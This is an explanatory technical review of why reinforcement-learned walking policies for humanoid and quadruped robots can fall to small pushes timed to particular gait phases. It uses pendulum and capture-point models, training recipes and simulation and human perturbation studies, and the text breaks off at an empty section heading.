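# Small pushes timed to the gait cycle that topple robust walking robots

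## Walking policies, gait phases and random pushes in training

Legged robots walk by repeating a stepping cycle on two or four legs, and they stay upright by correcting that cycle many times a second. Engineers used to write the corrections by hand, using simplified equations for a body balanced over its feet. Most current walking robots instead run a neural network, which designers train in simulation, where many copies of the robot walk, stumble and fall in parallel, and then load onto the machine. In *Mind the Phase*, Tommaselli, Godoy and colleagues (2026) call this the leading paradigm in legged locomotion. The resulting robots survive most random shoves, but much smaller disturbances can still make some of them fall if they are chosen to suit what the robot is doing at that instant.

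### What the network reads and outputs

A *policy* is the network that turns sensor readings into joint commands, typically about 50 times a second. For example, *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (Choi, Kim and Kim, 2026) describes a policy trained for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 motorized joints. At each time step, this policy receives 96 numbers. Three give the torso's rotation rate, three give the direction of gravity relative to the torso (in effect, its tilt), and three give the walking velocity commanded by the operator. The remaining 87 are the angles and speeds of the 29 joints and the 29 commands that the network issued one step earlier. The network takes in the five latest sets together, 480 numbers in all, and also has an internal memory.

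The policy has no input that directly measures a push, so it can react only once the torso has begun to tilt or the joints have moved off their targets. Choi and colleagues also do not give the policy the torso's forward speed, which a physical robot has to estimate.

The output is a set of 29 target angles, one per joint. A simple motor controller turns each target into a torque, by a rule that *GaitSpan* (2026) writes as

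$$\tau = K_p(\hat{q} - q) - K_d\,\dot{q}$$

where $\hat{q}$ is the target angle, $q$ the actual angle and $\dot{q}$ the joint's speed. The first term works like a spring pulling the joint toward its target, the second like a damper. With the knee stiffness of 150 that Choi and colleagues use, a knee that is 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) off target gets 15 newton-metres of torque. This inner loop often runs faster than the network. In the humanoid system of Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation*, the policy issues targets 50 times a second and the joint-level interface runs at 500. For 20 milliseconds at a time, then, the robot is a set of damped springs with fixed rest positions, and whatever happens in that interval has to wait for the next command.

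### Training by reward

Nobody tells the network which joint angles are right. *Reinforcement learning* has it try commands in simulation, scores the result at every time step with a number called the reward, and adjusts the network so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, describe the goal as a search for the network weights that make the following quantity as large as possible:

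$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_0 + \gamma\, r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots\,\right]$$

$\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable weights, $r_0$, $r_1$ and so on for the rewards at successive time steps, and $\gamma$ for a discount slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Choi and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.99, so at 50 steps a second, a reward one second away counts for about 60 percent of an immediate one. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over everything the simulator draws at random. Falls lower this average in proportion to how often they happen and how much reward the robot loses when it falls.

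The reward is a weighted sum of bonuses and penalties. For the G1, the largest bonuses are for matching the commanded walking speed and turning rate, and the robot gets a small bonus for every step on which it is still up. Penalties apply to tilting, jerky commands, energy use, joints at their limits and contact by anything other than the feet. Falling has no separate penalty, but it ends the episode, so the robot loses the reward it would have collected in the rest of its 20 seconds. Other designers do penalize falls; Banuş, Saranlı and Ankaralı (2026), in *Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control*, subtract 10 points when their four-legged robot falls.

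The usual training algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO). It collects a batch of experience, estimates whether each command led to a better or worse outcome than expected, and shifts the policy toward the better commands, while limiting how much any single shift can improve the objective. Choi and colleagues ran 1,024 simulated robots at once through 15,000 such updates, for a total of 368.6 million time steps, or about 85 days of continuous walking. The conventional version of their policy achieved sustained stepping only after about 7,000 updates, nearly half of the run.

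### The stepping cycle

A foot is in *stance* while it is on the ground and in *swing* while it moves through the air. *Touchdown* is the moment a swinging foot meets the ground and begins to bear load. A *stride* runs from one touchdown of a foot to the next touchdown of the same foot. *Gait phase* is the percentage of the current gait cycle that the robot has completed.

Across the four G1 policy variants that Choi and colleagues measured, a stride lasted between 0.31 and 0.50 seconds on average, and the foot left the ground 63 to 70 percent of the way through it. One variant had a stride of 0.344 seconds and lift-off at 65 percent. If its right foot runs exactly half a cycle behind the left, the right foot is still on the ground when the left touches down at 0 percent, and the robot spends about 50 milliseconds in *double support*, with both feet loaded. At 15 percent the right foot lifts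 and the robot enters *single support*, standing on the left foot alone for 120 milliseconds while the right leg swings forward. The right foot lands at 50 percent, the left lifts at 65, and the same sequence follows with the legs exchanged. The policy can send six commands during each period of single support.

A trotting four-legged robot moves its legs in diagonal pairs. In the controller of Banuş and colleagues, the front-right and hind-left feet are on the ground for one half of the cycle, and the front-left and hind-right feet for the other. In theory, the robot therefore always stands on two diagonally opposite feet. A full cycle nominally takes 0.4 seconds, so the robot switches pairs every 0.2 seconds.

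"Phase" can mean either the point in a controller's schedule or what the feet are physically doing. Many humanoid controllers run a fixed periodic clock that assigns each foot to swing or stance, as *TactileStep* (2026) notes. One such clock, in *Towards Bridging the Gap between Large-Scale Pretraining and Efficient Finetuning* (2026), centres the left foot's swing on 25 percent of the cycle and the right foot's on 75 percent. The policy receives the sine and cosine of the phase, so 99 percent and 1 percent have similar values. After a shove, a foot may land early or late, making the scheduled and physical phases differ. *TactileStep* therefore divides the gait more finely, adding a pre-landing phase before touchdown and a landing phase after it. Choi and colleagues trained their G1 policy without a clock; it learned its own rhythm, and they worked out the phase afterwards from the contacts.

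Papers also differ in where they start the gait cycle. Choi and colleagues put 0 percent at touchdown, whereas *Toward Robust, Contact-aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-manipulation* (2026), which compares pushes at four phases of a step, puts the switch between feet at 50 percent. A vulnerable point at 10 percent in one paper may therefore not be the same posture as 10 percent in another.

### Random friction, masses and kicks

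A simulator never matches the real robot exactly. The floor may be slicker or the battery heavier than the model assumes, and people may bump into the robot. The standard solution is *domain randomization*, in which the simulator randomly varies quantities such as friction, mass and pushes during training so that the policy has to work across the whole range. Choi and colleagues used the following ranges for a 33.34 kg robot.

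| Quantity | Range in training |
|---|---|
| Friction coefficient | 0.3 to 1.0 |
| Mass added to the torso | −1 to +3 kg |
| Velocity kick to the base | up to ±0.5 m/s forward/back and sideways, every 5 s |
| Starting position | ±0.5 m in each horizontal direction, any heading |
| Starting joint speeds | ±1.0 rad/s |

The simulator models a push as a kick, which instantly changes the velocity of the robot's base (its main body) instead of applying a force over time. With one kick every 5 seconds, the whole training run contains roughly 1.4 million kicks, spaced 10 to 16 strides apart. The training recipe does not tie kicks to a particular gait phase.

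Other humanoid training setups combine the same elements with different settings. *CAP* (2026) trains a G1 with larger but less frequent kicks, *SSR* (2026) uses weaker kicks and much heavier loads, and the *HoloMotion-1 Technical Report* (2026) uses kicks that include rotation, applied every few seconds.

| Recipe | Friction | Added mass | Horizontal kick | Time between kicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
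| Choi and colleagues | 0.3 to 1.0 | −1 to +3 kg | ±0.5 m/s | 5 s |
| *HoloMotion-1 Technical Report* | 0.3 to 1.6 (static) | −1 to +2 kg | ±0.5 m/s | 1 to 3 s |
| *CAP* | 0 to 1.25 | −5 to +5 kg | ±0.75 m/s | 16 s |
| *SSR* | 0.2 to 1.25 | −2 to +12.5 kg | ±0.4 m/s | 12 s |

Wang and colleagues' table lists nearly the same velocity kicks as HoloMotion-1, but it labels the range of 1 to 3 seconds "push duration" where HoloMotion-1 has "push interval". An instantaneous change of velocity has no duration, so the range is more likely the time between pushes than the length of each push.

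### Converting a push into a change of speed

Some researchers report pushes as forces, others as velocity kicks, and comparing the two takes one formula. The *impulse* of a push is its force multiplied by the time it acts, and dividing the impulse by the robot's mass gives the change in velocity:

$$F\,\Delta t = m\,\Delta v$$

A force of 100 newtons (N), roughly the weight of 10 kg, acting for 0.2 seconds delivers an impulse of 20 newton-seconds (N·s). This changes a 50 kg robot's velocity by 20 / 50 = 0.4 m/s, about a third of ordinary human walking speed. Shi and colleagues use similar pushes in one of their standard tests, with 0.2-second impacts of up to 100 N per horizontal axis, and *P-BFM* (2026) pushes a humanoid's pelvis with 50 to 200 N for 0.2 seconds.

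The formula includes only the effect of the push. During those 0.2 seconds the feet also push against the ground, gravity acts on any tilt, and the policy issues ten new commands, so the robot's measured speed may change by more or less than 0.4 m/s. Unlike a pure velocity kick, a force applied away from the centre of mass also rotates the body. To check whether the substitution matters for their own controller, Banuş and colleagues repeated their tests with 0.2-second forces matched in impulse to the kicks, and survival followed qualitatively similar trends.

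Even after the conversion, a velocity kick and a sustained force differ in timing. The kick happens at one exact gait phase. A 0.2-second force lasts for half of a 0.4-second trot cycle and more than half of the 0.344-second stride described above, so it can begin in single support and end after the next touchdown. Two pushes with equal impulse and the same starting phase can therefore act on quite different parts of the step.

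Whether a push is small therefore depends on several things, including the robot's mass and how long the force lasts. The 20 N·s push in the worked case would change the speed of the 15 kg quadruped in the study by Banuş and colleagues by 1.3 m/s. It would change the speed of the Unitree H2, a humanoid that *X-WBC* (2026) lists at about 70 kg, by less than 0.3 m/s. Duration matters just as much as mass, because a limit of 100 N allows a push of 20 N·s if the force lasts a fifth of a second and 100 N·s if it lasts a full second.

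An impulse of 20 N·s is small compared with what two robots have been reported to withstand. *ADP* (2026) reports a simulated humanoid policy that still succeeds in at least 80 percent of trials at 115.5 N·s, averaged over four push directions. That figure is consistent with a 33 kg robot whose speed changes instantly by 3.5 m/s. On hardware, the robot in *Booster Lab* (2026) stayed up after hits from a 10 kg ball released from a height of 1.3 metres, which its developers estimate at up to about 50 N·s. A 10 kg ball that has dropped 1.3 metres carries about that much momentum, so the estimate assumes that nearly all of it goes into the robot.

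The pushes used in training are the last standard for judging an attack, and probably the fairest. On the 33.34 kg G1, a 20 N·s push changes the velocity by 0.6 m/s, slightly more than the 0.5 m/s that Choi and colleagues' training recipe allows along one axis. The same push would fall inside the range used by *CAP* and well outside that of *SSR*. Banuş and colleagues trained their quadruped on kicks of up to 3 m/s, and it survived every test kick up to 2 m/s in all six directions. They stress that such results depend strongly on the disturbances a policy meets in training. Falls under pushes no stronger than those in training are harder to explain than falls under larger pushes, which show, unsurprisingly, that the policy does not extrapolate.

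Trained walking policies can withstand random pushes but still fall to pushes chosen to topple them. The G1 policies of Choi and colleagues survived more than 98 percent of their push-recovery trials with random pushes. Shi and colleagues trained a simple quadruped policy without random pushes, and it did not fall in 1,000 trials with them. A second network, trained to choose pushes under the same force limit, toppled that quadruped every time. Adding random forces of up to 100 N to the training of a similar policy helped it withstand stronger pushes, but a network held to the same 100 N still made it fall. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* that random sampling fails to pinpoint a policy's particular weaknesses. That leaves open whether the chosen pushes succeeded because of their timing.

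## Why the moment of a push matters

The same push can be harmless at one point in a step and topple the robot at another. After an earlier push, the disturbance has more time to grow before the next foot lands, but the robot also has more time to move that foot to a better spot. A simple pendulum model covers both effects, but the claim that timing matters first needs an exact definition.

### The vulnerable window

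Take one policy, walking at one speed on one kind of ground, and push it once. For each gait phase $\varphi$ at which the push begins and each direction $d$, there is a smallest impulse $I(\varphi, d)$ that makes the policy fall. An adversary with a budget of $B$ newton-seconds can topple the robot at phase $\varphi$ if this impulse is no larger than $B$ in at least one direction. The *vulnerable window* is the set of phases where that is so:

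$$W(B) = \{\varphi : \min_d I(\varphi, d) \le B\}$$

The policy's *worst-case robustness* is the lowest threshold anywhere in the cycle. If the budget is below this threshold, there is no window. As the budget grows above it, the window widens until it covers the whole cycle.

These thresholds are meaningful only once the experimenter has fixed how long the push lasts, what counts as a fall and how long to wait for one. With noisy sensors, the same push can topple the robot in one trial but not in another, so the threshold may have to be the impulse that causes a fall in, say, half of all trials. A robot could also fall after a push of 10 N·s but survive one of 12 N·s, if only the stronger push triggers a large corrective step. The definition uses the smallest toppling impulse because an adversary may choose any impulse within its budget.

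Some falls under a chosen disturbance involve no vulnerable window. A hard enough shove topples the robot at any phase of its gait, so the timing of the shove does not explain the fall.

A steady force acts throughout the gait cycle, so it has no particular timing. Such a force of 50 N, applied to a 50 kg robot at a height of 0.9 m, tips it about as much as moving its foothold by 9 cm would. The robot may stay upright by walking. In *Imprecise dynamic walking with time-projection control*, Faraji, Müllhaupt and Ijspeert (2018) commanded a simulated Atlas humanoid only to step on the spot. A steady push made it walk, and it went back to stepping on the spot when the push stopped.

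The effect of repeated pushes in step with the gait is harder to tell apart from that of a single well-timed push. Suppose a policy removes half of any disturbance with each step, and every step brings another identical push. The disturbance then builds up to twice that of one push (1 + ½ + ¼ and so on). If the policy removes only a fifth per step, it builds up to five times as much. Some controllers overshoot, and for those, pushes in alternating directions add up instead. One of the controllers that Faraji and colleagues simulated reacts to a push only at the start of the next step, and it overshoots during that step. A sequence of pushes can therefore topple a robot that would survive any one of them alone, whatever its phase. To show that a robot has a vulnerable window, an experiment has to deliver single pushes of equal impulse at different phases and find that the robot falls at some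 and survives at others.

### A pendulum that runs away from its foot

The *linear inverted pendulum* replaces the robot with a single mass that stays at a constant height $h$ on a massless leg, standing on a point. If the mass is at horizontal position $x$ and the foot at $u$, gravity and the leg together accelerate the mass away from the foot:

$$\ddot{x} = \omega^2 (x - u), \qquad \omega = \sqrt{g/h}$$

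For a height of 0.9 m, $\omega$ is 3.30 per second. The further the mass is from the foot, the harder it accelerates away.

Koolen (2011), in *Capturability-Based Analysis and Control of Legged Locomotion*, uses this model to work out where a robot has to step in order to stop. As long as the foot stays put, the quantity $\tfrac{1}{2}\dot{x}^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\omega^2(x-u)^2$ does not change. When the mass is moving toward the foot and this quantity is positive, the mass passes over the foot and speeds up on the other side. When it is negative, the mass stops short and falls back. At exactly zero, it comes to rest above the foot. Setting the quantity to zero and solving for the foot position gives the *capture point*:

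$$\xi = x + \frac{\dot{x}}{\omega}$$

If a robot's mass is above its foot and moving at 0.5 m/s, its capture point is 0.15 m ahead. Strictly, this is the *instantaneous* capture point, since the formula ignores whether the leg can reach it. Other researchers arrived at the same quantity independently. *Analytic Bipedal Walking with Fused Angles and Corrective Actions* (2020) traces one version, the "divergent component of motion", to 2009 work on Honda's ASIMO robot, and Koolen notes another in studies of human balance.

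Differentiating $\xi$ and substituting the equation for $\ddot{x}$ gives

$$\dot{\xi} = \omega(\xi - u)$$

The capture point moves away from the foot at a speed proportional to its distance from it, which makes the distance grow exponentially.

A kick changes the robot's velocity by $\Delta v$ and leaves its position alone, so it moves the capture point by $\Delta v/\omega$. Now compare the robot with an identical one that nobody pushed. Both stand on the same foothold, so the gap between their capture points also grows exponentially. With $\tau$ seconds left before touchdown, the gap at touchdown will be

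$$\frac{\Delta v}{\omega}\, e^{\omega\tau}$$

A push shifts the spot where the swing foot must land to cancel it in one step, and that shift grows until the foot lands. It grows 3.75-fold if the push comes with 0.4 seconds left in the step, but only 1.39-fold with 0.1 seconds left, so an earlier push disturbs the robot more by touchdown. Faraji and colleagues found the same pattern in a fuller model with three pendulums, where a push of fixed size and duration could have a more severe effect earlier in the step. They measured how far the robot had strayed from its normal gait at each touchdown, which accounts for the growth but not for whether the foot can still reach the right place.

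### A worked example

For that, the leg needs limits. Assume a robot that steps on the spot every 0.4 seconds, with its centre of mass 0.9 m high, and push it forward. Its swing foot can land at most 0.30 m beyond the planned spot and can move there at 2 m/s, starting 0.05 seconds after the push. The robot can cancel the push in one step if

$$\Delta v \le \omega\, e^{-\omega\tau} \times \min\big(0.30,\; 2(\tau - 0.05)\big)$$

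The table gives the largest velocity change the robot can survive. In the last two columns, the robot can also use later steps, each lasting 0.4 seconds with the same 0.30 m of extra reach.

| Time left before touchdown | Growth by touchdown | Possible foot correction | One step | Two steps | Any number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 s | 3.75× | 0.30 m | 0.26 m/s | 0.34 m/s | 0.36 m/s |
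| 0.20 s | 1.94× | 0.30 m | 0.51 m/s | 0.65 m/s | 0.70 m/s |
| 0.10 s | 1.39× | 0.10 m | 0.24 m/s | 0.43 m/s | 0.50 m/s |
| 0.05 s | 1.18× | 0 | 0 | 0.22 m/s | 0.31 m/s |

A push is safest 0.20 seconds before touchdown, when the foot has just enough time to use its full reach. An earlier push gives the disturbance longer to grow without extending the foot's reach, and a later one leaves too little time for the foot to reach fully. If the push comes in the last 0.05 seconds, the foot's landing point can no longer change, so the robot must rely entirely on the next step to recover, and by then the disturbance has grown for another full step.

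A push of up to 20 N·s, which changes a 50 kg robot's velocity by up to 0.4 m/s, can topple the robot even if it has unlimited steps to recover, but only from about 0.07 seconds before touchdown to 0.03 seconds after it, roughly a quarter of each step. At 15 N·s the robot can recover from a push at any point in the cycle, and above about 35 N·s a push at any point can topple it. Timing therefore decides the outcome only in the fairly narrow range between these limits.

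In *Capturability-based Analysis of Legged Robot with Consideration of Swing Legs*, Zhang and Fu (2016) also found a small gain from extra steps. They combined the same pendulum with a swing leg whose reach grows with the available time raised to a power of about 1.66, which they fitted in simulation. Across the leg strengths and step lengths they tried, a second step increased the largest survivable disturbance by 19 percent on average, a third by 5 percent and a fourth by less than 2 percent. They describe the problem as a competition between the swing leg and the stance leg, and conclude that faster swing legs are an advantage.

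The location of the weak phase depends on the gait. One G1 policy of Choi and colleagues keeps a foot in the air for only about 0.12 seconds. With the height, foot speed and delay assumed above, that foot could move at most 0.14 m off its planned path, so the 0.30 m limit on reach would not matter. One-step recovery would then be best right after lift-off, at about 0.31 m/s, and would get steadily worse until touchdown. The start of the swing is therefore the safest time to push this quick stepper, but one of the worst times to push the slow one. A rule such as "push early in swing" should not be applied to another robot without checking its step time and leg speed.

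### What the pendulum leaves out

Real robots have feet, so their ankles can move the point of support toward the toes or heel. *Push Recovery of a Humanoid Robot Based on Model Predictive Control* (2016) distinguishes this from swinging the upper body at the hips and from stepping. The ankle helps most when there is time to use it, so it makes early pushes less dangerous but does very little about late ones. If the robot in the example could shift its support by 5 cm once the reaction delay had passed, its one-step limit would rise from 0.26 to 0.36 m/s with 0.40 seconds left, but only from 0.24 to 0.26 m/s with 0.10 seconds left. Koolen added a finite foot to the pendulum and then a rotating upper body, and each addition increased the range of states from which it could recover.

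Other effects that the model omits make it harder for the robot to keep its balance. The model's leg has no mass, so swinging it quickly takes no effort and does not disturb the body. Its foot lands without impact, and its controller is given the exact capture point, which is not available to a policy that receives no forward speed. The model also has no double support, and a push that misses its centre of mass cannot rotate it.

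The timing of a push is harder to define when the force is sustained. The disturbance from each instant of force grows until touchdown, so a 0.2-second push that starts 0.40 seconds before touchdown has about the same effect as a brief kick 0.31 seconds before touchdown, close to the middle of the push. If one experimenter labels pushes by their start and another by their midpoint, they could place the same vulnerable window a quarter of a step apart.

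Because of these gaps, the table is a poor guide to the exact push a particular robot can withstand. The exponential growth and the limited time to move the foot apply more generally, and they are enough to explain why the phase of a push should matter.

### Sideways pushes

When a robot steps to recover from a sideways push, its legs can get in each other's way. A robot standing on its left foot can recover from a push to the right by landing its right foot farther out. A push to the left, away from the swing foot, requires a narrower step, and if the push is strong enough, the right leg would have to cross the left.

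*Walking Control Based on Step Timing Adaptation* (Khadiv, Herzog and colleagues, 2017) calls the direction in which the legs may collide *outward* and the opposite direction *inward*. Its simulated robot can step up to 20 cm wider than normal but only 10 cm narrower. With these limits and a fastest step of 0.2 seconds, the paper's formulas imply that the robot can recover if its capture point is up to about 16 cm too far inward or about 13 cm too far outward at the start of a step. An outward push is harder to survive because the robot has to take a narrow step before it can take a wide one.

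The timing of a push matters more sideways than forward, because walking robots sway from side to side. The robot in the worked example steps on the spot with its feet 0.20 m apart. Just after touchdown, its capture point is only 4 cm to the inside of the stance foot. An outward kick of 0.14 m/s pushes the capture point past the foot, and the body then tips over the foot instead of swinging back. Just before the next touchdown, the capture point is 16 cm to the inside, and the kick needed to push it past the foot is almost four times larger, at 0.52 m/s. Tipping over the foot does not guarantee a fall, since the robot may still manage a close or crossed step.

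Simulated robots also cope less well with sideways pushes overall. Faraji and colleagues found that their Atlas could recover from pushes of up to about 200 N·s forward or backward, but only about 60 N·s sideways. They attribute the gap partly to leg collisions and partly to the body already falling toward the swing side, so a push in that direction adds to the fall.

### A trotting quadruped

A trotting robot can shift its weight between the two diagonal feet it is standing on, so it has some control along the line between them. But it has as little support across that line as a biped on a point foot.

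For a four-legged robot, we assume that the centre of mass is 0.30 m high and that the feet form a rectangle 0.40 m long and 0.30 m wide. Its pendulum is shorter than the humanoid's, so it falls faster, with $\omega$ at 5.7 per second. In the trot of Banuş and colleagues, the robot changes diagonals every 0.2 seconds. In that time, a disturbance across the line between the two supporting feet grows 3.1-fold, nearly as much as the humanoid's grows in 0.4 seconds. A kick that adds 0.5 m/s in this direction right after a change of feet moves the capture point 27 cm by the next change.

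But the change of feet also helps. The two diagonals are nearly at right angles, so a disturbance across the old one is mostly along the new one, and the robot can absorb it by shifting weight between the feet that have just landed. Without redirecting any foot, it could take a kick across the diagonal of about 0.47 m/s right after a change and 0.84 m/s halfway to the next. A late push is therefore not especially dangerous to this robot, as it is to the biped, which needs time to move its foot. The calculation assumes plenty of grip, because holding the body back from one end of the diagonal takes a friction coefficient of about 0.8. On a smooth floor, the feet would slide first.

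The effect of a push's direction depends more on gait phase in a quadruped than in a biped. A push along the diagonal between the front-right and hind-left feet is easy to resist while those feet are down, but hard 0.2 seconds later. An adversary that always pushes in the same direction therefore has to get the timing right, while one that can choose any direction can find a weak one in either half of the cycle.

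### Trips and slips

A disturbance can also act on the swing foot. A knock there hardly changes the robot's speed but can stop the foot from reaching its planned position. If the foot lands 10 cm short, the capture point is 10 cm farther beyond it than planned, which is as bad as a push that adds 0.33 m/s to the body's speed at that instant. For a 50 kg robot, that push requires an impulse of 16.5 N·s, while stopping a foot and lower leg with an effective mass of 2 kg, moving at 2 m/s, requires about 4 N·s.

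The effect of a small push depends on when it occurs in the gait cycle. During stance, a foot carrying the full weight of a 50 kg robot on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.6 can resist nearly 300 N of horizontal force before it slides. During swing, only the leg's motors and inertia resist the push. The leg has time to recover if the push comes early in the swing, but not if it comes late.

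A slip also changes the distance between the stance foot and the capture point, but it does so by moving the foot. If the foot slides 5 cm away from the capture point, balance is affected as much as by a 0.17 m/s kick. Khadiv and colleagues pushed the stance foot of a simulated humanoid to the left with 400 N for 0.2 seconds. The foot slid, the capture point moved right faster than before, and the robot recovered by stepping farther to the right.

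A foot can easily slip at touchdown because it carries little load and may still be moving. With 100 N on it and a friction coefficient of 0.5, a horizontal force of 50 N is enough to move it. Faraji and colleagues tuned their controller to reserve the last 20 percent of each step for bringing the foot to rest relative to the ground. They warn that shortening this period risks a horizontal impact or a slip. A robot that moves its foot quickly to a new spot after a late push uses up this time.

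The recovery step needs more friction too. In the pendulum model, the ratio of horizontal to vertical force at the foot equals the foot's horizontal distance from the centre of mass divided by the height. When the robot in the worked example takes its largest one-step correction with 0.20 seconds left, the foot lands about 19 cm farther from the centre of mass than usual, and the friction coefficient it needs rises by 0.21. On a floor with a coefficient near 0.3, the slipperiest that Choi and colleagues included in training, that could use up most of the available grip. The same push, at the same phase and with the same response, can therefore topple a robot on polished tile when it wouldn't on carpet.

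### Physical limits and policy weaknesses

When a small push at some phase topples a robot, the fall may have been unavoidable, or the policy may have responded badly. Koolen distinguishes these cases using the *viability kernel*, the set of all states from which at least one course of action keeps the robot from ever falling. Once a robot leaves this set, no controller can bring it back. For each phase and push direction, the physical limit is the smallest impulse that pushes the robot out of the kernel. A policy's own threshold can't exceed this limit. The phases where the limit is within the push budget form a window in which no controller could withstand every allowed push. In the rest of the vulnerable window, falls result from the policy's response.

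For the pendulum, this boundary has an exact formula. Khadiv and colleagues, building on Koolen's analysis, show that a forward-walking robot can keep going only if the distance from its foot to the capture point at the start of a step is at most

$$\frac{L_{\max}}{e^{\omega T_{\min}} - 1}$$

where $L_{\max}$ is the longest possible step and $T_{\min}$ the shortest step time. Their robot has a centre of mass 0.8 m high, steps of up to 0.5 m and a minimum step time of 0.2 seconds, which puts the limit at 49 cm. If the capture point is 1 cm beyond it, the longest and quickest step leaves it 2 cm beyond, the next 4 cm, and so on until the robot falls. If it is inside the limit, the longest and quickest step always keeps it there.

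If the same robot took a fixed 0.5 seconds per step, its limit would be only 11 cm. Between 11 and 49 cm, it would fall only because its controller did not shorten its steps. The worked example has the same flaw. At its weakest moment, 0.05 seconds before touchdown, the robot can survive 0.31 m/s because every later step takes 0.4 seconds. If it could shorten those steps to 0.2 seconds, it would survive about 0.90 m/s, and the window around touchdown at a budget of 20 N·s would disappear. The window follows from simple physics once the step time is fixed, but the controller is what fixes the step time. *Footstep Adjustment for Biped Push Recovery on Slippery Surfaces* (2021) describes a controller that changes the step time when a push takes the robot outside its safe region, so that a new safe region includes the robot's current state.

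The boundary is much harder to find for anything more realistic than a pendulum. Koolen thinks a direct search would probably take too much computation for a complex robot. Faraji and colleagues approximated the boundary for their three-pendulum model with the dimensions of Atlas. They limited hip torque to 260 newton-metres and foot placement to 0.8 leg lengths from the hip, and counted a state as survivable if any sequence of torques could bring the robot under control within six steps. At 1.5 steps per second, their own controller recovered from most of these states. At 3 steps per second, it failed to recover from more of them, because other controllers could use more complicated patterns of hip torque. Making the legs heavier shrank the survivable set, and no controller within those limits could recover from the states that were lost.

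Without such a map, it is easier to show that a fall was avoidable than that it was unavoidable. If a different controller survives the same push from the same state, the first one had a weakness. If every controller tried so far falls, the push may be beyond the physical limit, or nobody may have found the right response yet.

The policy also partly determines the robot's state at the moment of the push. A policy that walks with long, slow steps or with its feet close together may pass through postures from which no action can prevent a fall after a 10 N·s push, while another policy on the same robot might never enter those postures. Such a fall counts as a physical limit if we consider only the instant of the push, but as a weakness of the policy if we consider how it walks.

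## Measurements of how recovery depends on push timing

In the pendulum model, the deviation caused by an early push has longer to grow before touchdown, while a late push leaves less time to move the foot. Researchers have tested which effect matters more by applying the same disturbance at different phases of the gait cycle to simulated walkers, a biped robot and people. Some found early pushes worse and others found late ones worse, largely because they measured different things.

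### Two simulations that disagree

Faraji and colleagues found that a push could disturb their three-pendulum model more if it came earlier in the step. They tested the model stepping on the spot with no controller, with one that corrects the gait once per step, and with one that corrects it continuously. They tracked the error over three touchdowns. Longer pushes disturbed the model more, especially if they started early. At the first touchdown, the error under the once-per-step controller was almost as large as with no controller.

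Both controllers still brought the model back to its normal gait. The test therefore ranks pushes by how much they disturb the gait, not by how likely they are to cause a fall. The linear model also has no limits on hip torque or step length, so it can't reproduce falls in which the foot doesn't get far enough in time.

In *Learning a Control Policy for Fall Prevention on an Assistive Walking Device*, Kumar, Ha and colleagues (2019) found that pushes late in the leg's swing were more dangerous than early ones. They used reinforcement learning to train a simulated human to walk, then fitted it with a hip device that has its own learned policy, which takes over when a classifier predicts a fall. The device can apply up to 30 newton-metres at each hip. They pushed the walker for 40 milliseconds at 10, 30, 60 or 90 percent of the left leg's swing. For each timing, they mapped the push strengths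 and directions from which the walker returned to a steady gait.

This range was largest at 30 percent of swing and smallest at 90 percent, with a difference of about 28 percent in area. For comparison, switching on the hip device increased the area by 35 percent. The safest of the four moments was 30 percent rather than 10 percent, which fits the pendulum model's prediction that the safest point is partway through the step. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a push just before heel strike leaves too little time to adjust the foot. Their walker senses its own state 40 milliseconds late. If its swing lasts about 0.4 seconds, as in ordinary human walking, a push at 90 percent starts about 40 milliseconds before touchdown, so the foot lands before the policy can respond.

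The 28 percent figure refers to an area with two dimensions, forward and sideways force. If that area shrinks evenly, the average push the walker can survive drops by only 12 to 15 percent. In the worked pendulum example, the limit fell by more than half between the safest moment and the most dangerous one. The walker's limit could also drop much more than average in one direction, and an adversary could exploit this by pushing only in that direction.

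Kumar and colleagues trained their walking policy with random pushes of up to 800 N for 50 milliseconds, enough to change the walker's speed by about 0.5 m/s. They also randomized the pushes' timing within the gait cycle, so training covered all phases. The walker still recovered worse from pushes at some phases than at others.

### The step that is pushed and the step after it

Leestma, Golyski and colleagues (2023), in *Linking whole-body angular momentum and step placement during perturbed human walking*, found both patterns in the same group of people. Eleven volunteers walked at 1.25 m/s on a treadmill mounted on a movable platform. The platform occasionally slid 5, 10 or 15 cm in one of eight directions, starting either halfway through double support or 25, 50 or 75 percent of the way through single support. Each volunteer experienced all 96 combinations three times. Because people's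 step timing varies, some slides missed their target phase, so the researchers sorted the slides afterwards by when they had actually started.

The main measurement was whole-body angular momentum, which describes how the body and limbs are rotating about the centre of mass. Its sum over a step shows how far the body has tipped. The researchers compared this sum and the foot's position at landing with each person's normal variation.

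Slides that began in double support caused the largest deviations in the step in which they occurred. Slides that began in the middle or late part of single support caused the largest deviations in the following step, which the researchers call the recovery step. After a late slide, the foot lands roughly where it was already going, and the correction has to happen in the next step.

The same shift appears in how closely step width followed the body's sideways tipping. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in step width explained by a straight-line fit to the tipping.

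| Start of the slide | Same step | Recovery step |
|---|---|---|
| Double support | 0.52 | 0.09 |
| Early single support | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Middle of single support | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Late single support | 0.01 | 0.25 |

Even after a late slide, tipping accounts for only a quarter of the variation in the width of the recovery step. Leestma and colleagues think people had time by then to use their ankles, arms and torso as well.

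In 27 trials, ordinary stepping was not enough to recover, and the volunteer jumped, briefly lifting both feet off the ground. Eighteen of these jumps followed slides in late single support, eight followed slides in mid single support, and one followed a slide in double support. Jumps were the closest thing to falls in these results, and by that measure the late slides were clearly worse.

The two simulations disagree mostly because they measured different outcomes. Faraji and colleagues measured the effect of a push at touchdown, when the effect of an early push has grown the most and a late push has had little time to show its effect. Kumar and colleagues waited to see whether the walker recovered, which is the relevant measure for determining what topples a robot.

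### How long it takes to redirect a foot

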